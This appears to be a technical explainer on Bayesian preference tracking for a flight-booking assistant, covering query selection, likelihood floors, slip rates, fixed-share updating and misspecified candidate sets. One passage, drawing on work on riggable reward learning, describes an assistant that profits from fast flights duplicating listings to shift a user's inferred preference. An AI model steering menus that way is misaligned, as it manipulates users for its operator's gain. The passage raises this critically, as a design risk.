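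Volume removal, an older criterion, shows why the formula has to account for the user's own uncertainty. It chooses the menu expected to eliminate the most prior probability, which amounts to making the predicted choice probabilities as equal as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a menu of identical options is optimal by this criterion. In the flight example, three copies of one flight score 0.667 and Menu 1 scores 0.653. In practice the search often stops at a better menu by accident, but the questions can still be very hard to answer. A robot using volume removal to learn how fast to move would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain avoids such questions because the answer would be nearly random whatever the person's preferences.

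*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria in a study with people. Each participant answered 30 questions about robot movements, 15 chosen by each criterion. Learning was significantly faster with information gain, which also led to fewer wrong answers, especially in the early questions.

People may also ignore a question or get tired of answering. *Dynamic Question Design* multiplies the expected gain by the probability of getting an answer, estimated separately for each number of options. By this measure, Menu 1 is still better than Menu 2 unless travellers answer it less than half as often. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question and stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. The builder then has to decide how many nats to subtract for each minute of the user's time.

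### Information that improves the recommendation

A menu can be informative without improving the assistant's recommendation. After the user has chosen F1 and G1, another choice from Menu 1 would give 0.11 nats of information on average. But if the assistant only has to recommend either G1 or G2, the extra choice has no value for that decision. The assistant already favours G1, and would still favour it if the user chose F3, the strongest evidence for speed on the menu.

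The expected value of information measures how much the user's choice is expected to improve the recommendation. For each choice the user might make, the assistant computes the new posterior and the expected utility of its best recommendation. It averages these utilities over the possible choices and subtracts the expected utility of its current best recommendation. Vendrov and colleagues prefer this measure to information gain because often only a small part of the information matters for the recommendation.

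The measure can undervalue a question when the assistant looks only one question ahead. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) points out that two questions can be valuable together even if neither has any value alone. In the example, three choices of F3 in a row would change the recommendation from G1 to G2, but one or two would not. An assistant that relied on the one-step value would therefore never ask the first question.

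Information gain does not have this problem. If a menu has an expected gain of zero, all the remaining candidates predict the same choice probabilities, so the assistant learns nothing from showing it, even repeatedly. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that choosing the most informative question each time comes close to the best possible sequence if the assistant can ask somewhat more questions. Planning ahead may still help when the number of questions is fixed. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) search through possible sequences of questions and answers, and report that this reduces uncertainty more than the simpler rules they compared.

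A booking assistant can often search every menu exhaustively one step ahead. With 200 flights there are about 1.3 million menus of three, so with 544 candidates the search needs about 2 billion choice probabilities. Vendrov and colleagues describe a faster method, query iteration, which starts with any menu and finds the best recommendation after each possible choice. These recommendations become the next menu, and the process repeats until the menu stops changing. It works because a menu that is good to recommend from is also good to learn from, as explained in the section on the Luce rule.

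### When the assistant picks the menus

Bayes' rule still applies when the assistant chooses menus based on earlier choices. The assistant uses only the history to choose a menu, so given that history, the probability of showing a particular menu is the same under every candidate and cancels. But if the traveller filters the list, for example by asking for nonstop flights only, the filter depends on the traveller's preferences, so the tracker should include it as evidence.

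The assistant also cannot expect to move the posterior in a chosen direction. Before a choice from Menu 1, the tracker predicts F1, F2 and F3 with probabilities 0.390, 0.238 and 0.372. A's posterior would be 0.677 after F1, 0.224 after F2 and 0.043 after F3. The average of these posteriors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, equals A's prior of one third. The same is true for every candidate and every menu.

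*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process with this property unriggable. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact. If the mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor, the child decides the outcome by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, if a traveller has no settled preference and forms one from the flights on display, a preference tracker that chooses those flights can influence the preference it learns.

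The guarantee also depends on the choice model, because the average uses the tracker's own predictions. It can fail when a menu contains duplicate listings, as in the section on the Luce rule. An assistant that earned more from fast flights could list F1 four times, and an ordinary softmax would gradually shift a balanced traveller's posterior from B towards C. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. A builder whose assistant has a financial interest in the result should therefore separate the part that selects menus from the part that earns commissions.

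Users can respond strategically as well. If cheap offers go to people who seem to care about price, a traveller has a reason to imitate candidate A. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, where a regulator infers people's profiles from their choices and pays larger subsidies to those who are harder to persuade. In earlier models people could just report a false profile, but here they have to keep making choices they do not want, which lowers their utility. Araldo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gain from this pretence, which is lower when the profiles are harder to tell apart. Slow learning makes recommendations less accurate, but it also gives users less reason to mislead the tracker.

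## Putting a floor under the likelihood

A traveller can mislead the tracker by accident, since one click on the wrong flight can take nearly all the probability away from the right candidate. A floor under the likelihood limits how much any single choice can shift the probabilities.

### Three ways to lose a candidate

A hard likelihood permanently eliminates a candidate the first time the user chooses an option that the candidate doesn't rank highest. If a user slips in one round out of twenty, their own preference vector has a 23 percent chance of being eliminated within five rounds and a 51 percent chance within fourteen. Qiu and colleagues, whose simulated users never slip, note that people do not always choose the option with the highest utility. The section on testing gives the measured effect of users who slip. Methods that keep only the preferences consistent with every answer have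 the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues warn that one biased answer can exclude the true preference.

The second cause is rounding. Storing log-weights prevents most of it, but a program can still fail if it computes the softmax probability before taking its logarithm. If two flights' utilities differ by 1 and β = 20, a user picks the worse flight with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹. Half precision rounds this to zero, so the logarithm becomes minus infinity.

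In exact arithmetic, a softmax with a finite β never eliminates anything. Let R be the largest gap in utility between any two of the m options on a menu. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the strength of the chosen option leaves 1 over a sum of m terms. One of these terms is 1 and the others are at most exp(βR), so

P(o | θ, M) ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) exp(βR))

Wang and colleagues use a softmax likelihood for this reason, and say that it removes the risk of excluding the true preference. But with three flights, β = 20 and a gap of 1, the lower limit on the likelihood is about one in a billion. A high β can therefore leave a candidate with a probability that is positive but too small for any realistic number of bookings to restore.

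### Clipping and mixing

The simplest floor is a clip, which replaces every likelihood below ε with ε:

P_clip(o) = max(P(o), ε)

The alternative is to mix the softmax with random choice:

P_mix(o) = (1 − ε) P(o) + ε/m

The mixture describes a user who follows the softmax most of the time but clicks on a random option with probability ε. For candidate C on Menu 1, with β = 20 and ε = 0.05, the likelihoods are as follows.

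| | F1 | F2 | F3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.00001 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 1 |
| Clip | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.992 | 1.092 |
| Mixture | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.959 | 1 |

Only the mixture is still a probability distribution over the menu, so the tracker can use it, but not the clipped values, to predict choices and compute a menu's expected information gain. The mixture also solves the rounding problem, because it equals ε/m even when the softmax probability rounds to zero.

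Replacing the softmax in the mixture with the hard likelihood gives the constant error rate from the section on the Luce rule, with η = ε/m. The η = 0.1 used there therefore corresponds to ε = 0.3.

The mixture is common in work that trains AI systems on human judgements. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned a reward function from people's comparisons of short video clips. Its choice model is a softmax with a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, instead reverses the teacher's answer with probability ε. With two options, this gives

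(1 − ε) P(o) + ε (1 − P(o)) = (1 − 2ε) P(o) + ε

which is the mixture with a random-choice rate of 2ε. A builder who copies a value of ε from another project therefore has to check whether it is the rate of reversed answers or of random ones.

### How much a slip can cost

Under the mixture, every likelihood lies between ε/m and 1 − ε + ε/m. One choice can therefore change the odds between two candidates by at most the ratio of these limits:

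(1 − ε + ε/m) / (ε/m) = 1 + m(1 − ε)/ε

With three flights and ε = 0.05, one slip can change the odds by at most a factor of 58. Likelihoods multiply, so k slips can change the odds by at most 58ᵏ. Clipping the likelihood at ε instead limits the change to 1/ε for one slip, here 20, and 1/εᵏ for k slips. The mixture's limit is higher because its floor is ε/m, which is a third of ε on a menu of three.

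Suppose C is the true candidate and the tracker uses β = 20 with equal priors. The user slips once by choosing F1 from Menu 1 and then chooses F3 every time. The table gives C's posterior probability after the slip and after further choices of F3.

| Likelihood | After the slip | After 1 F3 | After 3 F3 | After 10 F3 | C overtakes B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
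| Softmax | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 10 choices |
| Mixture, ε = 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.9995 | 3 choices |
| Clip, ε = 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.9999 | 2 choices |

With the plain softmax, the slip is about 25,000 times as probable under B as under C. Each choice of F3 is only three times as probable under C as under B, so the tracker needs ten correct choices to offset one slip. With the mixture, the slip is 20 times as probable under B as under C, and three correct choices are enough. Clipping the likelihood at 0.0167, the mixture's floor, would also take three.

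Under the hard likelihood, the slip eliminates C and the user's first choice of F3 eliminates A. B then has probability 1 and keeps it, however many times the user chooses F3.

The floor also raises the rate of slips the tracker can tolerate in the long run. If the user takes F1 in more than about 10 percent of rounds and F3 in the rest, a tracker with the plain softmax eventually settles on B. With the mixture, this happens only above about 26 percent.

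Having a positive ε matters much more than its exact value. C overtakes B after 3 choices with ε = 0.1, after 5 with ε = 0.01 and after 7 with ε = 0.001. This hundredfold reduction in ε roughly doubles the recovery time, because the penalty for a slip depends on the logarithm of ε.

### Why a lower β is not a substitute

At β = 5 without a floor, C also overtakes B after three choices of F3. But lowering β changes the predictions for every menu, while a floor mainly changes them where the softmax gives one option a probability close to 1. The table gives the probability that a user picks the worse of two flights.

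| Gap in utility | β = 20 | β = 5 | β = 20 with mixture, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.076 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

A lower β makes the penalty for a slip grow more slowly with the gap, but the penalty still has no upper limit. A traveller is as likely to tap the wrong line on a phone when the gap is large as when it is small. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gives this as the reason for its 10 percent, saying that people make some errors at a constant rate, even when the difference in reward is extreme.

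The other drawback of a low β is that the tracker learns little from close decisions. At β = 5, it assigns a 27 percent chance of a mistake to a choice with a gap of 0.2, so a careful user's choices there would have little effect on its estimates. With β = 20 and a floor, that chance is 4 percent. Users differ in how well they judge close decisions and in how often they slip, so a builder needs β for the first and ε for the second.

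### What the floor costs

A floor limits the strength of good evidence as well as bad. At β = 20, one choice of F3 is 73,000 times as probable under C as under A without the floor, but only 57 times as probable with it. Even with a perfectly reliable user, the tracker then needs two choices instead of one to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. The floor barely affects the comparison between C and B, where a choice of F3 multiplies the odds by 2.88 with the floor and 2.98 without it. Preference inference mostly involves separating similar candidates, where single choices are never strong evidence, so the floor usually slows it only slightly.

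Clipping also erases the difference between two candidates whenever both likelihoods fall below the clip. If the user chooses F2, the softmax likelihoods at β = 20 are 0.0017 under A and 0.0082 under C, which favors C by about 5 to 1. A clip at 0.05 raises both to 0.05, so the choice no longer distinguishes them. The mixture preserves their order but reduces the ratio to 1.3 to 1.

A fixed clip can also be too high for a long menu. On a results page with 30 flights, random choice gives each flight a probability of 0.033, so a clip at 0.05 would exceed the prediction for a user with no preference. The mixture avoids this because its floor is ε divided by the number of options.

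The most misleading effect is a pull towards extreme candidates. Suppose a user chooses between two flights and takes the first 90 percent of the time. The true candidate predicts (0.9, 0.1), and another with more extreme weights predicts (0.94, 0.06). A clip at ε = 0.1 leaves the true candidate's predictions unchanged but turns the other's into (0.94, 0.1). The extreme candidate now does better whenever the user takes the first flight and equally well otherwise. It gains an average of 0.039 nats per choice over the true candidate, enough to reach odds of 99 to 1 after about 120 choices. A candidate that predicts (1, 0) gains even more, 0.095 nats per choice. The tracker would represent a traveller with a clear but moderate preference as caring about almost nothing else.

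The mixture has a milder version of this problem, and only if ε is higher than the user's real slip rate. If the user in the example never clicks at random, a mixture with ε = 0.1 turns the true prediction into (0.86, 0.14) and the more extreme one into (0.896, 0.104). The second is closer to how the user behaves. The more extreme candidate gains only 0.007 nats per choice, so it would need about 640 choices to reach odds of 99 to 1, and the bias goes no further than a candidate that predicts 0.944. If the user does click at random 10 percent of the time, there is no bias.

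Dividing the clipped values by their sum would make them probabilities again, but candidates below the clip could still tie or nearly tie. The mixture is as easy to program and has fewer side effects, so there is little reason to clip.

### Estimating the slip rate

Psychologists who study perception have long had to estimate slips. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two displays contains a faint pattern, and the experimenter varies its contrast. The psychometric function relates the probability of a correct answer to the strength of the stimulus x:

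ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

F rises from 0 to 1, and its slope has the same role as β. The guess rate γ is 1/m, where m is the number of options. The lapse rate λ is the probability of a wrong answer when the stimulus is as strong as possible, for example because the observer blinked. In the mixture, λ = ε(m − 1)/m, which is smaller than ε because a random click sometimes lands on the right option.

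Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show that a single lapse can distort the fit of a model with no lapse rate. Their example has six blocks of 50 trials. In the block with the strongest stimulus, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks and guesses wrong on the last. If the lapse rate λ is fixed at 0, this one answer reduces the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If λ can vary between 0 and 0.06, the best fit has λ = 0.014 and a slope of 1.062, almost the same as before the lapse.

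This happens because the log-likelihood of an error approaches minus infinity as the predicted probability of a correct answer approaches 1. With λ at 0, only a shallower curve can avoid this. Wichmann and Hill chose an unusually strong last stimulus, which makes the effect larger than in many experiments. The same bias will make a preference tracker's β too low if it is fitted without a slip rate and users sometimes slip on easy decisions.

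Many experimenters have nevertheless fixed the lapse rate at zero or a small constant. *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that they often do not check the value they choose, and that a wrong value can bias the parameter they want to measure by an unknown amount.

Estimating β and ε separately requires some easy decisions. Suppose every menu a user sees has two flights with a gap of 0.5, and the user picks the worse one 7.6 percent of the time. These choices fit β = 5 with no slips and β = 20 with ε = 0.15 equally well. At a gap of 1, the first explanation predicts errors in 0.7 percent of choices and the second in 7.6 percent. Wichmann and Hill warn that the fit can return a misleadingly large lapse rate λ when there are no data at high levels of performance.

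Menus where one flight is worse on every feature are good for estimating ε, the rate of random clicks, because choosing that flight is a mistake for any user with positive weights. With (0.9, 0.9) against (0.2, 0.2), the gap is 0.7 under A, B and C, and the softmax probability of an error at β = 20 is less than one in a million. If travellers take the worse flight on 5 of 200 such menus, their error rate is 2.5 percent. Half of all random clicks land on the better flight, so ε is about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.02. This estimate would be too high if some travellers chose the worse flight for a reason the assistant doesn't record, such as the airline.

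A service with enough data can fit ε together with the rest of the choice model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* does not explain how it chose 10 percent. The 2022 paper also tests the mixture, but it learns ε from data using cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest). It keeps ε between 0 and 1 by writing it as a logistic function of an unrestricted number.

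Published error rates are usually too high to use as ε, because they include mistakes on close decisions. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12 to 37 percent. To simulate a similar range, *Crowd-PrefRL* varied β from 0.1 to 10 and drew a separate rate of accidental errors between 0 and 0.2.

The slip rate can also differ between users. In Cai and Li's model, the attentiveness η is 1 − ε for a menu of two. They tested two descriptions of how it varies, one with two types of user (casual and attentive) and one with a continuous beta distribution. Their algorithm can also exclude implausible explanations, such as a user having a very strong preference but hardly paying attention, if the builder knows that people rarely prefer one language model's answers more than 70 percent of the time.

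For a single new user, a builder can add ε to the joint grid. With 544 directions, six values of β and four of ε, the grid has 13,056 combinations. The prior on ε, like the prior on β, should come from earlier users.

### Preferences that change

A likelihood floor limits the effect of each choice, but evidence from repeated choices can still add up without limit. Suppose a business traveller takes F3 twenty times, then starts paying for their own flights and takes F1 every time. With β = 20 and the mixture at ε = 0.05, B overtakes C after 8 choices of F1, but A becomes the most probable candidate only after 57. This is because the tracker assumes that one preference vector explains the whole history, and for a long time B is the best compromise.

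The remedy is a floor on the posterior. After each update, the tracker moves a small share α of the probability back to the prior P₀:

P(θₖ) for the next round = (1 − α) P(θₖ | choices so far) + α P₀(θₖ)

This is the fixed-share rule from Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), a paper on combining predictions from several experts when the best expert changes over time. Here the experts are the candidates, and the rule adds only constant work per candidate in each round.

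With α = 0.01 and the same sequence of choices, A becomes the most probable candidate after two choices of F1, with a probability of 0.79. Before the change, no candidate's prior for the next round could fall below 0.0033, so A started from a much higher probability than it would have without the floor.

The rule is still exact Bayesian inference, but for a model in which the user's preferences can change between rounds. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it as a hidden Markov model. Here the hidden state is the user's preference vector. The user keeps the same vector with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws one from the prior, which may be the same vector again. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes the two extremes. At α = 0 the rule is the ordinary Bayesian update, and at α = 1 the tracker starts each round from the prior and so learns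 nothing from earlier choices.

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, give a bound that helps with choosing α. Compare the tracker with one that knows every preference vector the user will have and when each change will happen. With N candidates, a uniform prior, T rounds and s changes, the fixed-share tracker's total log-loss is higher by at most

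(s + 1) ln N + s ln(1/α) + (T − s − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

The bound is 17.6 nats, or 0.44 per booking, for 544 candidates, 40 bookings, one change and α = 0.01. Guessing at random among three flights gives a log loss of 1.1 nats per booking. The bound is lowest when α = s/(T − 1), roughly the fraction of rounds in which the preference changes, so a builder who expects a change about once in 50 bookings can set α to 0.02.

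A traveller who alternates between work trips and holidays may return to the same two preference vectors every year, but the ordinary fixed-share rule has to pick each one out again from all 544 candidates. Bousquet and Warmuth distribute the share α according to the tracker's earlier posteriors instead of the prior, so a candidate that was once probable keeps more probability than one that never fitted. In their bounds, each return to a known preference adds a loss of about the logarithm of the number of recurring preferences, here ln 2 = 0.7 nats instead of ln 544 = 6.3, plus a term for locating the change. A simple version weights all past posteriors equally, so the program needs to store only their average.

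Fixed share makes the tracker less certain about users whose preferences are stable. After twenty choices of F3, one slip to F1 reduces C's probability from 0.998 to 0.77 with α = 0.01, but without sharing it would stay above 0.9999. Fixed share puts a floor under the posterior, which is a poor substitute for a floor under the likelihood. With fixed share and the plain softmax at β = 20, the same slip would reduce C's probability to less than 1 percent, because the tracker would treat it as a change of preference. A booking assistant may well need both floors, with ε set from the rate of slips and α from the rate of real changes.

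The posterior floor can restore a candidate after a hard likelihood has eliminated it. In the recovery example, C never overtakes B without sharing, but with α = 0.01 it does so after four choices of F3. Sharing gives probability only to candidates in the set, so neither kind of floor helps if the user's preference is missing from it.

### Forgetting old choices

The tracker can also follow changing preferences by giving old choices less weight. Before each update, it multiplies all the log-odds by a forgetting factor ρ slightly below 1, so a choice made n rounds ago counts ρⁿ times as much as a new one. The total weight of all choices approaches that of 100 new ones at ρ = 0.99 and 10 at ρ = 0.9.

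Raftery, Kárný and Ettler used forgetting in dynamic model averaging, a forecasting method in which the correct model can change over time. *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* (2022) describes their rule as exponentially discounting Bayes factors, the ratios that measure how strongly the data favour one model over another.

For the traveller who switches from F3 to F1, A becomes the most probable candidate after 42 choices at ρ = 0.99 and after 12 at ρ = 0.9. Fixed share reacts faster because it limits how improbable a candidate can become, while forgetting only shrinks the evidence by a constant fraction each round. Forgetting also cannot restore a candidate that a hard likelihood has eliminated, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

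Software may combine the two without making this obvious. R-universe's *Dynamic Model Averaging*, the manual of a package for the method, lists default forgetting parameters of 0.99 and a small constant, 0.001 divided by the number of models, that keeps the models' probabilities away from zero. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) shows that a safeguard against underflow also affects how quickly the weights respond to new data. With three candidates, a floor of 0.001/3 on the posterior would limit the log-odds against A to about 8 nats, which two choices of F1 are enough to reverse. Adding such a constant only to prevent numerical errors therefore also determines how fast the tracker can switch to a different candidate.

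## Checking whether the candidate set covers the true preference

The candidates' probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the candidates resembles the user. The posterior settles on the user's true preference vector if four conditions hold:

1. The vector is in the candidate set and has a positive prior.
2. The features include everything that affects the user's choices.
3. The choice model, including β and the rate of slips, describes how the user chooses.
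4. The menus make the true vector predict different choices from every other candidate.

### A candidate set without the true vector

Suppose a traveller has the vector (0.7, 0.3), exactly midway between A and B. At β = 5 the traveller and the three candidates choose from Menu 1 with these probabilities:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | KL divergence from the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 0.590 | 0.265 | 0.145 | 0 |
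| A | 0.792 | 0.160 | 0.048 | 0.121 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| C | 0.045 | 0.221 | 0.734 | 1.334 |

On average, each choice changes the log-odds of A over B by 0.034 nats in favour of A, which is B's divergence minus A's. By the law of large numbers, the total change eventually grows in proportion to the number of choices, so the probability the tracker assigns to A approaches 1, even though A is not the traveller's true preference.

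Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior under certain conditions ends up confined to a set of points he called the asymptotic carrier. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk also noted the connection with KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the points with the least KL divergence from the true distribution, even in infinite-dimensional models. Their theorem requires enough prior probability near the closest point and a limit on the model's complexity. With a finite list of candidates and a softmax, a positive prior on the closest candidate is enough.

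The traveller in the example is almost equally far from A and B, so the tracker settles slowly. A single choice of F3 shifts the log-odds by 1.9 towards B, more than fifty times the average shift towards A per choice. After 100 choices, the tracker assigns a probability above 99 percent to A for about 46 percent of such travellers, and to B for about 22 percent. A's probability exceeds 99 percent for 95 percent of them only after about 2,900 choices. A high posterior probability is therefore weak evidence that the tracker has settled.

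If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Berk gives an example in which it does not converge to any distribution over the asymptotic carrier. The same can happen with flights if the candidate set contains only A and C, the traveller's true vector is B and every menu offers (1, 0) and (0, 1). The traveller picks each flight half the time, but each choice multiplies or divides the odds of A against C by 55. After 100 choices, the odds favour one candidate by at least 3,000 to 1 in 92 percent of cases, and later choices keep reversing which candidate is favoured. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right.

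More data can also make the recommendations worse. When A and B have equal probability, the posterior mean is exactly the traveller's true weights, (0.7, 0.3), so the assistant recommends as if it knew the traveller's preferences. Once more data has given A nearly all the probability, the assistant acts as if the traveller would pay 9 euros to save an hour, when the traveller would actually pay 34. It then recommends H1 = (0.9, 0.2) over H2 = (0.8, 0.8), which gives the traveller 0.11 less utility.

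The candidate the tracker settles on also depends on the menus. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that all observations come from the same distribution, which is true only if the traveller sees the same menu every time. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) discusses a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but not identically distributed. For a tracker, what matters then is the average divergence over the menus shown. If this traveller only chose between H1 and H2, B would have a lower divergence than A (0.053 against 0.059), and the tracker would settle on B.

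### How close a candidate has to be

The true vector doesn't have to be on the list if a candidate predicts nearly the same choices. Let θ be the true vector and θ′ the nearest candidate, and let δ = Σᵢ |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| be the total absolute distance between them. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, then on any menu:

- the log-probabilities of any option under θ and θ′ differ by at most βδ;
- the KL divergence from θ to θ′ is at most β²δ²/8.

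To prove the first bound, let d(o) = β(θ′ − θ)·φ(o), the change in option o's score when we replace θ with θ′. Two options differ by at most 1 in each feature, so their values of d differ by at most βδ. All the values of d on a menu therefore lie in an interval of length at most βδ. Changing the scores multiplies each option's strength by exp(d(o)), so

P(o | θ′, M) = P(o | θ, M) exp(d(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(o′ | θ, M) exp(d(o′)), summed over the options o′ in M

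The log-probability of o changes by d(o) − ln Z. Z is a weighted average of the exponentials of d, so ln Z, like d(o), lies between the smallest and largest values of d. The two therefore differ by at most βδ.

For the second bound, move gradually from θ to θ′ with the vectors θ + t(θ′ − θ), where t runs from 0 to 1. Let d̄ be the average of d(o) under the true choice probabilities. The divergence from θ to the vector at t is

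K(t) = ln Σ P(o | θ, M) exp(t d(o)) − t d̄

Both K(0) and K′(0) are zero. The second derivative K″(t) is the variance of d under the choice probabilities at t. A quantity that stays within an interval of length L is always within L/2 of the midpoint, so its variance is at most L²/4. Therefore K″(t) ≤ β²δ²/4, and integrating twice from 0 to 1 gives K(1) ≤ β²δ²/8. This argument is known as Hoeffding's lemma.

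The δ between the traveller and A is 0.4, so the bound on the divergence at β = 5 is 0.5. The divergence on Menu 1 is 0.12. The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every menu.

The bound depends on the product βδ, so a tracker with twice the β needs a grid twice as fine for the same guarantee. Suppose the builder wants a divergence of at most 0.01 nats. At 0.01 nats, it would take about 460 choices for the true vector to reach odds of 99 to 1 over its neighbour, even if it were on the list. Meeting this limit requires a distance δ of at most 0.057 at β = 5 and 0.014 at β = 20. For two weights that sum to one, this takes 19 candidates at β = 5 and 72 at β = 20. For four weights, it takes 9,139 and 497,640.

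We can use the same reasoning to check whether Qiu and colleagues' five levels are fine enough for a traveller with candidate A's weights. The closest vector is (1, 0), with δ = 0.2, and at β = 5 its divergence on Menu 1 is only 0.018. If one flight is 40 euros cheaper and the other is 4.5 hours faster, a traveller with A's weights is indifferent between them, but (1, 0) favours the cheaper one. The divergence on this pair is 0.03 at β = 5 and 0.43 at β = 20. At β = 5, (1, 0) is close enough to predict this traveller's choices, but an assistant that acted on it would choose a flight five hours longer to save one euro.

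With a hard likelihood, β is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for any grid. If a traveller's true preference is (0.7, 0.3) and they never make mistakes, three choices can rule out all three candidates. Choosing F1 from Menu 1 rules out C, and choosing H2 over H1 rules out A. Choosing a flight that is 0.4 better on cheapness over one that is 0.6 better on speed rules out B.

### A feature the candidates leave out

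A finer grid cannot cover the true preference if the user cares about something the features do not record. Suppose a traveller values price and speed equally, as in candidate B, but also collects points with the airline that operates F1. If the points are worth 0.3 in utility, the traveller takes F1 69 percent of the time and F2 and F3 15 percent each. The divergence of these choice probabilities is 0.27 from B's but only 0.08 from those of candidate A, who cares almost only about price. After about 25 choices, the odds typically reach 99 to 1 for A. On a route where this airline has the expensive flight, the assistant will recommend the wrong flight.

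*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes the same problem in robots. A person pushes a robot arm away because it passes too close to her. The robot's list of possible objectives does not include keeping its distance from people, but the push also brings the arm nearer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over objectives does not prevent this, because the distribution covers only the objectives on the list.

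*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the inverse temperature, β, to check the candidate set. If a person's input looks nearly random under every candidate, the candidate set is probably at fault. The experiments used a joint grid of 19 preference vectors, all of length 1, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. After each update, the method finds the most probable β for every vector. If all of these values are below a threshold, the robot can stop and ask the person for clarification, or ignore the input. Ignoring it is partly automatic, because an input has no effect on the posterior at β = 0.

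Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidates combined three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What the people demonstrated | Was the feature in the candidate set? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the correct vector in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keeping away from the person's body | No | Low β for every vector |
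| The same, from another starting position | No, but some paths also avoided the laptop | High β on the laptop vector for those paths, low β for the others |
| Keeping close to the table | Yes | Unclear after one demonstration, correct after all twelve |

The third row shows the method's main weakness. A missing feature that correlates with a recorded one can produce a confident wrong answer. The fourth row shows the opposite error. Most people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would bring it down at once, so sensible demonstrations looked noisy.

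When people correct a moving robot by pushing it, the full grid is too slow. Bobu and colleagues instead compared the effort of each push with the smallest effort that would have changed the recorded features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the easiest push with the same effect, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the weight on effort. A sideways push that happens to lower the arm is an inefficient way to lower it, so it gets a low β̂. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and learns less when this probability is low. In a test with twelve more people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's features included the one they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

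They then ran a study in which twelve participants corrected the robot on four tasks, two of them involving a feature it lacked. Compared with a fixed β, the method significantly reduced regret on those two tasks (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference on the others (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. We would expect this, because the method keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it the missing feature. The sample was small, and ten of the twelve had a technical background.

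In the flight examples, this method would not reveal a problem on Menu 1. Candidate A at β = 2.5 makes exactly the same predictions there as (0.7, 0.3) at β = 5. For the traveller who collects points, A fits best at β = 3.2. Both values are plausible for an ordinary, slightly careless traveller. A menu of H1 and H2 would reveal the problem in the first case, because A at β = 2.5 predicts that the traveller chooses H2 48 percent of the time, while the traveller actually chooses it 63 percent of the time.

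### Features that a user taught poorly

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. It models a demonstration's probability as proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where βᵢ measures how carefully the person attended to feature i. If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations fit any weight θᵢ equally well, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature or was busy with something else.

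Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who control a feature keep it within a narrow range, so a wide spread suggests that they neglected it. What counts as wide differs between features, so the researchers simulate robots that do and do not optimise each one and compare the spreads. The robot then names the doubtful features and asks for new demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests.

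*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose which two options to compare. Its prior keeps the posterior for well-taught features, is flat for neglected ones and is concentrated near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. The most informative questions are therefore about the neglected features. In simulation, this prior did up to 30.8 percent better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, telling people which features to attend to gave a further significant improvement.

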